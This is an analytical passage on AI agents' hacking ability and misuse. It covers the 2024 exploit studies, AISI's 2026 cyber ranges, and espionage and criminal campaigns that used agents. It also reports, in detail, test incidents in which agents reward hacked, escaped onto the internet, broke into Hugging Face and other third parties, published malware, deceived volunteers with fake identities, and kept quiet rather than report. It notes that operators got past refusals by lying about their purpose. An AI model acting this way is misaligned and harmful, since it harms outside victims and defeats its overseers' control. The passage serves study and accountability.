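Rohlf's objection to the second study was more damaging. Fang and colleagues had pointed out that GPT-4 could not have memorised 11 of their 15 flaws, which became public after its training data ended, but the agent could search the web. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found ready-made exploits online for 11 of the flaws, all linked from the official database entries. He concluded that GPT-4 had probably been fetching and assembling other people's work. When he gave GPT-4 only the description of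 one flaw, it failed, because the description left out a detail that the published exploits include.

One failed attempt at one flaw proves little about the other 14. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* lends some support to his reading. Despite its headline, it reported that GPT-4 needed the full description and further information from the links in it. Outsiders could not check what the agent had used, because the researchers published neither its code nor its output. They said OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompts.

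The Stack, a technology news site, messaged the lead researcher about the paper and got no reply. It also showed the paper to Alex Bazhaniuk, the technology chief of the security company Eclypsium, who said it contained "no real evidence". A follow-up paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, comes closest to answering the criticism. It reports that single agents did badly on flaws nobody had described to them, because they struggled to explore many possibilities and plan far ahead, but that teams of agents could exploit such flaws. This addresses the result of one in 15, but not Rohlf's complaint about secrecy.

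Another critic, Shanchieh Yang, doubted that the agents were autonomous at all. In an IBM article (Gregory, 2024), he called language models a "co-pilot" for hacking, because a person has to give them instructions and feedback. This only partly fits the 2024 experiments, in which people instructed the agents but gave no feedback once a run had started.

Kang accepted part of the case against alarm. According to Adams, he said that GPT-4 did not unlock anything that an expert human couldn't do. Rohlf similarly warned against confusing what AI can do with what *only* AI can do. But whether the agent invented the exploit or downloaded it makes no difference to the owner of an unpatched server.

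### Capability in late 2026

The scores from 2024 are out of date. Rohlf wrote in April 2024 that there was little evidence that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. That was reasonable given the evidence he had, but it is no longer true.

AISI, the British institute, now tests models on simulated company networks, where an agent has to carry out many steps in sequence. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

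AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent has to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the builders did not plant a route for the agent to find.

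Two OpenAI models solved it anyway, AISI announced on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an unrelated fault cut short one more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under the same conditions above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Its runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168.

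These results make it harder to attribute the skill to human coaching. GPT-4 had needed six documents and a carefully written prompt to do well on small websites. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the Zero Energy agents received only the objective, although they started on a computer designed for security testing. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Rohlf's explanation for the 2024 results does not work here either, because AISI had switched the internet off and the agents could not look up somebody else's exploit.

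People did make the test easier in other ways. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and one important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they had no passwords. Help Net Security adds that the network was small and lacked the cloud services most organisations use. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

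AISI treated its results as a minimum because it thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could each improve them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would matter most to someone worried about misuse.

The company Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, covers attacks on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

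A review of one earlier model shows how hard it is to say exactly what has improved. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index. Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. In ExploitGym, for example, the model gets a description of a real flaw and has to exploit it, much as GPT-4 did in April 2024.

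The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, after Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected companies to secure their software, 21 notable organisations disclosed serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline. But these efforts came with up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models had already been strong. In two years, models had gone from rarely exploiting a flaw without a description of it to finding flaws so well that the best could no longer be distinguished by tests of that skill.

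The ability is also not limited to one company. AISI found that successors to the open models that scored zero in 2024 were about as good at hacking as closed models only four to seven months older. This fits Andrew Bird's argument that hacking ability comes with general programming ability, but it doesn't rule out that developers could train a model to have one without the other.

### Why the scores cannot measure propensity

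In the notation used earlier, P(m, i, a, s), all these experiments varied the model m, and sometimes the supporting material, but the instructions i always included a request to break in. Running them more often would give a more precise estimate of what a model does when told to attack, but it would not show what the same model would do if somebody asked it to book a gym class.

The choice of targets also limited what these experiments could show. On the 2024 test sites, the agents' task was to attack the sites. In Zero Energy, the agents had permission to attack the network, and the internet was off, so they could not attack an outside company by mistake. An agent that would never attack a stranger's server could therefore get the same perfect score as one that would do so whenever it helped.

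Companies use capability scores to decide on precautions, and ordering the agent to attack doesn't make the scores less useful for that purpose. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other criteria, the model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. A perfectly obedient model could meet that definition.

The transcripts of a capability test can show more than its score because they record how the agent reached the goal. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The cheating is evidence about what models choose to do, although the tests were designed to measure something else. AISI has also built simulations to test whether models attack unauthorised targets. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, which it could not have learned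 from the model's perfect record on Zero Energy.

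## Reports of people using agents to attack

By 2025, spies and criminals were using agents to attack real targets. A person wanted the harm in each of these attacks, so "misuse of a tool" describes them better than it describes any other cases. It is less clear how much of each attack the person carried out and how much the agent did.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations and, as far as Anthropic could confirm, got into "a handful".

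Human operators chose the targets and built a program that split each attack into tasks for several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got past this by lying about their purpose. Claude then did most of the searching, breaking in and sorting of stolen data. It stopped for approval before the most serious steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions from a person.

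Anthropic also estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In its shorter summary, Anthropic made the larger claim that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". The figure apparently excludes building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system.

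The share of the work an AI does in an attack does not measure its share of the responsibility. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack, which would not have gone ahead without that approval.

Outside researchers complained mainly about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has hit them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to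 intervene.

These gaps weaken the claims about Claude's role more than the claim that an attack took place. Anthropic had access to logs that its critics could not read. But it also made the unflattering admission that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. Murray (2025) suggested in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that this might explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded.

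Anthropic's 90 per cent figure is the proportion of the work that Claude did, not how often it complied or succeeded. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security executive Dan Tentler seems to misread that figure when he objects by asking why models would give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time.

### The intrusions in Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli company Dream said it had recovered the complete working files of a hacking operation against an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the attackers built their system on two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. The system ran up to eight agents at once, in 12 waves over about four days in July.

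Dream reported that the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents also probed Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. These numbers are Dream's own, and the company declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter (2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

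Liu wrote in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that experts believe this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Taiwan's digital ministry instead said the hackers had combined conventional methods with AI agents, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that somebody still had to choose whom to attack and set an objective.

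Both descriptions could be accurate if Dream meant the steps within each wave and the ministry meant the whole operation. As in the 2024 website study, "autonomous" can mean that the agent worked without help after a person gave the order.

The system appears to have handled its errors better than Claude had the year before. SecureWorld reports that the system discarded seven false findings and repeatedly checked the rest before accepting them. Anthropic had called invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which looks smaller now if Dream's account is right. The models refused some steps at first, and here too the operators misrepresented their purpose.

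### A criminal with modest skills

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a less impressive attacker who reached many more victims. Amazon found that a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably seeking money, broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices whose owners had left the login pages open to the internet.

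At least two commercial AI services wrote the attacker's software and planned the attacks. The attacker used them more as a programmer and adviser than as an agent running by itself, so of these cases, this one is closest to a person using a tool.

The investigators could compare the AI's contribution with the attacker's because the attacker had left plans, notes and code on a publicly accessible server. They rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The plans were technically accurate, but when a victim's network did not match them, the attacker could not work out why an attack had failed or come up with another one. The notes record repeated failures against well-maintained systems, after which the attacker moved on to easier ones. The AI seems to have expanded what this attacker could attempt without helping much when something unexpected happened.

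### An agent that changed target

A case from May 2026 is less clearly just misuse of a tool. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an attacker who sent commands by phone message to an agent running the Chinese model DeepSeek. In one session, the agent looked for servers running the program Langflow and tried to break into them. When this failed, it wrote that there were probably no Langflow servers it could exploit.

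It then compared ten families of software by how serious their known flaws were and how widely people used them, and chose another program, n8n. It found more than 25,000 installations in China, checked about 40 addresses and identified three with a vulnerable version. It failed to get into those as well.

Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) states that no human had asked the agent to change its target, which is slightly more than the evidence shows. Unit 42 recovered no instructions after the initial task, but that doesn't prove there were none. If the task was to break into whatever was vulnerable, the agent was still following it when it changed from one program to another.

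Even on that reading, misuse doesn't fully explain the case, because the model's choice helped determine who was attacked. The owners of the n8n servers became targets because a model had compared software products, and the attacker may never have heard of any of these owners. This differs from misuse as we usually think of it, where we assume the misuser decides who gets hurt. The attacker is still to blame, as someone would be who sent an accomplice to find an unlocked house.

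The agent also exposed the attacker's own programs, passwords for AI services and target lists to the internet when it responded to a command by starting a file server in the wrong folder. Unit 42 found the operation through this exposure. Nobody had wanted it, so the agent malfunctioned during a deliberate attack.

The attacker did better in separate manual attacks, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems, while the agent's own attempts compromised nobody. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed narrowly and would have succeeded against less well-configured targets. This is plausible, but the session shows only that the agent could choose targets and keep trying.

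### Does misuse clear the technology?

People who blame the user can point to a guilty person in all of these cases. The main counter-argument is that an attack takes skill and labour as well as intent, and many people have only the intent. Suppose 10,000 people would like to rob companies online and 100 of them know how (both figures are invented). If agents enable another 900 to do it, the number of capable attackers grows tenfold without anyone becoming more malicious. A person would still be to blame for each attack, but the increase would be due to the agents.

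Investigators who have seen attackers' records generally think agents let attackers do more with fewer people. Klein estimated that the 2025 campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) goes further, saying that the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals has "collapsed". One of its examples is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform.

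All of these are estimates of what would have happened without AI. No report shows the same attacker working without it, and ordinary automated tools can also try weak passwords on thousands of devices. Amazon's case is the most persuasive because the attacker got stuck where the AI's plans stopped working, which suggests that the person could not have written those plans. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give similar people the same targets and let only some of them use AI.

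Case reports are an even worse guide to how common such attacks are. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Attackers can also run a model on their own machines, where no developer sees their requests. Il Foglio says the North Korean group Kimsuky has done this. Amazon's investigators and Unit 42 learned as much as they did because the attackers had left their files exposed, so careful attackers are probably under-represented.

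The largest sample, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), has similar limits. The researchers analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second. But they picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score measures how concerning an account's activity is, not whether an attack worked.

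The same sample suggests that few attackers handed whole operations over to Claude. About 69 per cent of the accounts used it to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5 per cent used it to move between systems inside a victim's network. The latter group had higher risk scores on average.

### What defenders and the police can do

Anthropic says it releases such models because defenders need the same abilities. Its team used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, pointed out in SecureWorld that the agents in Taiwan relied on known kinds of weakness, such as poor passwords, which the owners could have found and fixed first.

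This reply works only if defenders use the ability quickly. A hospital with old servers and no security staff is no safer just because a model could find its flaws. Dream argued that the cost of a competent attack had collapsed while the cost of defence had not. A Center for AI Safety newsletter reported a warning in August 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated fully automated defence to match the attacks.

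Another reply is that human intent is the cause that law and policing can act on. A court can punish a person, and fear of punishment may deter others, while threatening a model with prison would achieve nothing. This is a good reason to pursue attackers, but it does not show that the model made no difference. Punishment also depends on finding the attacker.

AI may make it harder to identify attackers. Neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed who was behind the July attacks. Anthropic says an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, since an individual can now do work that once required a state. It also found criminals running attacks through AI accounts stolen from other customers, so the activity appeared under the account owners' names.

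### Holding back the ability itself

Some developers already treat hacking ability as a hazard, whoever uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a large increase in its hacking ability. Guru and colleagues explain that the company wanted to study the model's abilities and design safeguards before attackers could use it. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August over similar concerns, according to the Center for AI Safety.

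Neither decision required believing that the model would attack anyone without being asked. Governments restrict explosives on the same reasoning, and Shevlane and colleagues likewise argue that sufficient capability alone should trigger precautions.

Criminals evidently value AI's hacking ability too. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. By September, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, its most capable models. The restrictions and safeguards may have worked, but attackers may instead have preferred other models, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

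Restricted release does not help with a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor or ban an attacker who runs a private copy. AISI found that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so withholding a closed model may mainly delay, rather than prevent, attackers' access to a similar ability.

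## Investigations of tests in which agents attacked outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that agents in their hacking tests had attacked people or companies unconnected to the tests. The agents had orders to hack something, but no spy or criminal had told them to attack these victims.

These incidents are unusually well documented because the investigators had records of nearly everything the agents did and, in many cases, of the reasoning the agents wrote out first. However, the organisations were largely investigating themselves. By the end of August, outsiders had published their own findings only in OpenAI's case.

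### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws in real software, which has 898 tasks, each with a flag to retrieve. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out an investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the instructions told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

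The runs began on 7 July and involved tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had left out the filters, system instructions and reviewing model that come with its products.

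The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal store that they all shared. Some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July, one of them used the store to post a request for help, and this grew into an unauthorised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also found previously unknown flaws in the store's software and used them to reach the internet.

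On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, which somebody had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. About 700 agents joined the break-in over the next three days. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read parts of private datasets. During the break-in, they broke into a system that somebody had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base.

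If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents used the board and no more than 3.5 per cent joined the attack. But METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The low overall rate is therefore poor evidence of restraint, because few agents had the opportunity to join. The 90 per cent figure is not a fair estimate for agents in general either, since many of the agents on the board had found it while looking for a way to cheat.

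### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI and METR disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, and they inferred that Hugging Face might host some. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

METR's version better fits what the agents had already worked out. Within hours of the first message, they could calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal one. But they had also inferred from the ExploitGym research paper that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find code or records in Hugging Face's systems that showed how to get past this check.

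OpenAI had not implemented the check. According to METR, an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had already calculated, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even as a way of cheating.

METR also examined 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or the records of other runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30. METR warned that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer.

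These counts are less reliable than they look. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and only six days on OpenAI's premises, so it had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that they had misrepresented something. OpenAI also defined the period under investigation and could remove confidential material from the report, although METR stated that it had marked any omission important to its conclusions. The point about the flags is better supported, because the agents' own messages record that they had them.

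This was reward hacking on either account, with the test score as the goal. METR's account is less flattering because in it the agents were trying to defeat a check that they expected would enforce a rule, which goes further than ignoring the rule and stealing an answer. Some also experimented with tampering with the records of their own runs so that the scorer would accept a flag.

A desire for a high score doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but might give the others useful information. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 21 cited helping other agents as a reason for joining. No human asked for the attack, but 25 had received an assignment from another agent. One researcher told METR that the agents had been through training in which they collaborated with each other, which might explain this cooperation.

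### Tasks that nobody could complete

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. They included these targets unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to exploit.

OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model. This share may be lower than the developers' estimate because OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents passed a task, so an agent could pass an impossible task by another route.

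Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Let D be the number of tasks discussed. Then 0.93D of the 198 unsolved tasks came up, compared with 0.07D of the 700 solved ones. Dividing one proportion by the other gives

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

This is strong evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, but it doesn't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of working longer. An agent stops when it solves its task, so one that can't solve it has more time to misbehave. OpenAI found that the more reasoning it allowed an agent, the more likely the agent was to join the board. A small share of the discussed tasks had been solved by at least one model, so a task didn't have to be impossible to lead agents to the board.

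People chose the tasks, and if they had left out the impossible ones, most of the agents would probably never have looked for help. This supports blaming the set-up. But customers often ask for things they can't have, such as the place Andrew Bird wanted in a full gym class, so an impossible task is a more ordinary trigger than the strange prompt sought in the month-long search.

### The agents that held back

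Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded Hugging Face was a permitted target. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that noticed another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it altogether. A second agent had gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it, but kept using stolen credentials for other things.

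In a third, odder case, an agent proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people into helping with an attack), and the first agent dropped the plan. Evidently the agents' training had given them some limits, but these ruled out emailing a stranger to ask for access more firmly than breaking into a company.

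METR also searched for agents that had considered telling a human what was going on. It found between three and six, but none of them told anyone. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

There is plenty of evidence for blaming OpenAI for these events. The company gave agents impossible tasks and a shared service through which they could make contact, removed the safeguards and used a model it had trained not to give up. It had also received warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the software store. They shut it down and made some fixes, and hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July,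 four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

These failures explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why an agent would write that a target was off limits and then attack it. The instructions set a limit, at least on how to get the flag, and the agents spent days trying to get around it. So many agents took part that the attack is hard to dismiss as one freak run, although their 700 decisions were far from independent because the agents were encouraging each other. The incident is therefore good evidence that this research model would do serious harm unasked. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, because the published accounts don't give the number of Sol agents that OpenAI launched. It is also weaker evidence about the company's products, because OpenAI reports that extra instructions and safeguards make such break-ins far rarer in them.

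### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe.

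The testing company Irregular had built all four capture-the-flag exercises, each with a fictional company as the target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. It was not told which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic had switched off the external filters, although the models had received their usual safety training. Each agent worked alone, without a message board.

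| Model | What went wrong with the task | What its reasoning said about the outside systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Almost always that they belonged to the exercise | Gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on the intended target | That the company was real but part of the exercise | Got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and, in one run, apparently deleted a user's account |
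| Claude Mythos 5 | The public software registry that it tried to use was the real one | That they were simulated | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | The test environment shut the target down after 24 hours | That they were a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Broke into a company's systems, then stopped |

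In three of the four incidents, an agent had failed to get the flag from its intended target, or could no longer reach it, before it attacked anyone else. These situations resemble the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, although the exercises, models and developers were different.

The case of the early version of Opus 4.6 best supports the view that the set-up was to blame. When the agent found that it could no longer reach its target, it used a command to abort the task. The command failed because of another mistake in Anthropic's configuration, and the agent tried to give up seven more times during the run. It therefore had no working way to quit when it broke into someone else's system. That excuses it only partly, since it could have stopped acting and waited for its budget to run out.

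Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional one's. In its reasoning, it described the website as real and the people in the database as real users. Even so, it assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the website from the exercise network and the names matched. Anthropic found that the model almost never considered whether anybody had authorised the attack.

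Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It needed an email address to open the account required for publishing, and it spent a large part of the run trying to get one, including looking for money to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package, which was available for about an hour before the registry removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it. If so, the damage was small mostly because of who happened to download the package.

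The internal research model was the only one that spent much effort checking whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was not, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into a company unconnected to the exercise. When it recognised the company's name, it declared the system out of scope and stopped. In its July account, Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that its most recent model had stopped, but later re-runs suggested that this was partly luck.

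All four models received the same false statement about internet access. One tried to quit, one stopped late and two carried on. Their conduct is hard to compare because each model had a different exercise, and three of the four appear in only a single run. Opus 4.7 might have stopped too if its victim had not shared a name with its target. Anthropic pointed out that this was not a controlled comparison.

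### Could Claude have known?

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but it revised that view after re-running parts of them. The July argument is still the best defence of the models. If an agent has no internet access, everything it can reach must belong to the exercise. Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing company website does not prove that the company is real. An agent that trusts its instructions would reasonably conclude that it was allowed to attack.

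In further defence of Mythos 5, Anthropic thinks it plausible that the exercise's designers intended the agent to plant a malicious package, presumably in a simulated registry. If so, the agent found the intended solution but carried it out outside the simulation.

This defence holds only if the agent had no good reason to doubt what it was told. It fails for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that the company was real. From then on, the attack depended on an assumption about permission that the agent had made up, and no longer on the false statement about internet access.

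The case of Mythos 5 is harder to judge. In its reasoning, it called the environment simulated nearly every time the question arose, so it did not openly decide to harm a real person. But looking for real money to buy a real phone number is hard to mistake for part of a capture-the-flag task. Even in its more lenient July account, Anthropic said that a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths the agent went to, that this was no longer just an exercise.

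The set-up was also at fault. Nobody had checked that the machines were offline or watched the runs as they happened, and nobody noticed the January incident until August. Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had listed the permitted systems. Listing them would have taken little effort, and because nobody did, it is hard to say that Claude broke a limit anyone had set.

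### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, the main difference from Anthropic's cases is that AISI deliberately allowed internet access. One reason was to let agents download tools.

Agents had to solve a hacking challenge on one of two simulated networks. AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models and disabled the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test, on the live internet.

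Most of the 19 came from a single effort by an agent running Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into an open-source project, software that volunteers maintain in public. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent appears to have mistaken the project for part of its task. It researched the project's maintainers and emailed them under invented identities.

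When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then posed as an independent reviewer, using a second account, to vouch for the code. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to post the review a few minutes after the denial so that the two would not look coordinated. A human maintainer rejected the code. Another person ran it in an isolated environment to see what it did, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

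AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

Agents cooperated here as they did at OpenAI, but on a much smaller scale. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these.

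Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was not at all surprised by the result, because AISI had put no limits on the agents' network access and had turned the filters off. Other details of the tests support his view. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering, and nobody was monitoring the runs with tools designed to catch such behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. An agent that thinks it can finish only by breaking the rules, and has open network access and no filters, is in much the same position as the agents given impossible ExploitGym tasks.

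But some agents went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistaken prompts can't be the whole explanation. The task also didn't require agents to invent people and lie to a volunteer. AISI gave the agents an opportunity to deceive people, and one model's agents used it far more than the others did.

### Nine runs out of 43

AISI's test allows a comparison that the other two incidents do not, because it put several models into the same broad set-up.

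| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the set-up alone were responsible, the ten runs should have been spread more evenly. If they had fallen at random among the 78 runs of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them only about 2 per cent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the model contributed something, and against the view that an agent only passes along what people put in.

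That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they were not. Later agents could pick up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public, so one bad run could lead to another. Also, if Mythos 5 happened to get more of the mistaken prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, part of the gap would be due to the prompts.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers five models with an average of only about nine runs each. A model as prone to this as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine runs about one time in eight. Pooling all 44 runs gives a better estimate, but it only shows that the combined rate is probably below about 7 per cent, and one model could have a higher rate than the other four.

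The counts also don't separate inclination from skill. A less capable agent might never get as far as running several convincing fake identities.

The two investigations together make a stronger case against Mythos 5 than either does alone. In an exercise built by Irregular, it published malicious software after being told it was offline. It also tried to get malicious code into a public project during an AISI test in which internet access was deliberately enabled. The two set-ups had little in common apart from the model, the missing filters and the order to hack something. GPT-5.6 Sol also appears in two of the investigations, because a small share of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on it.

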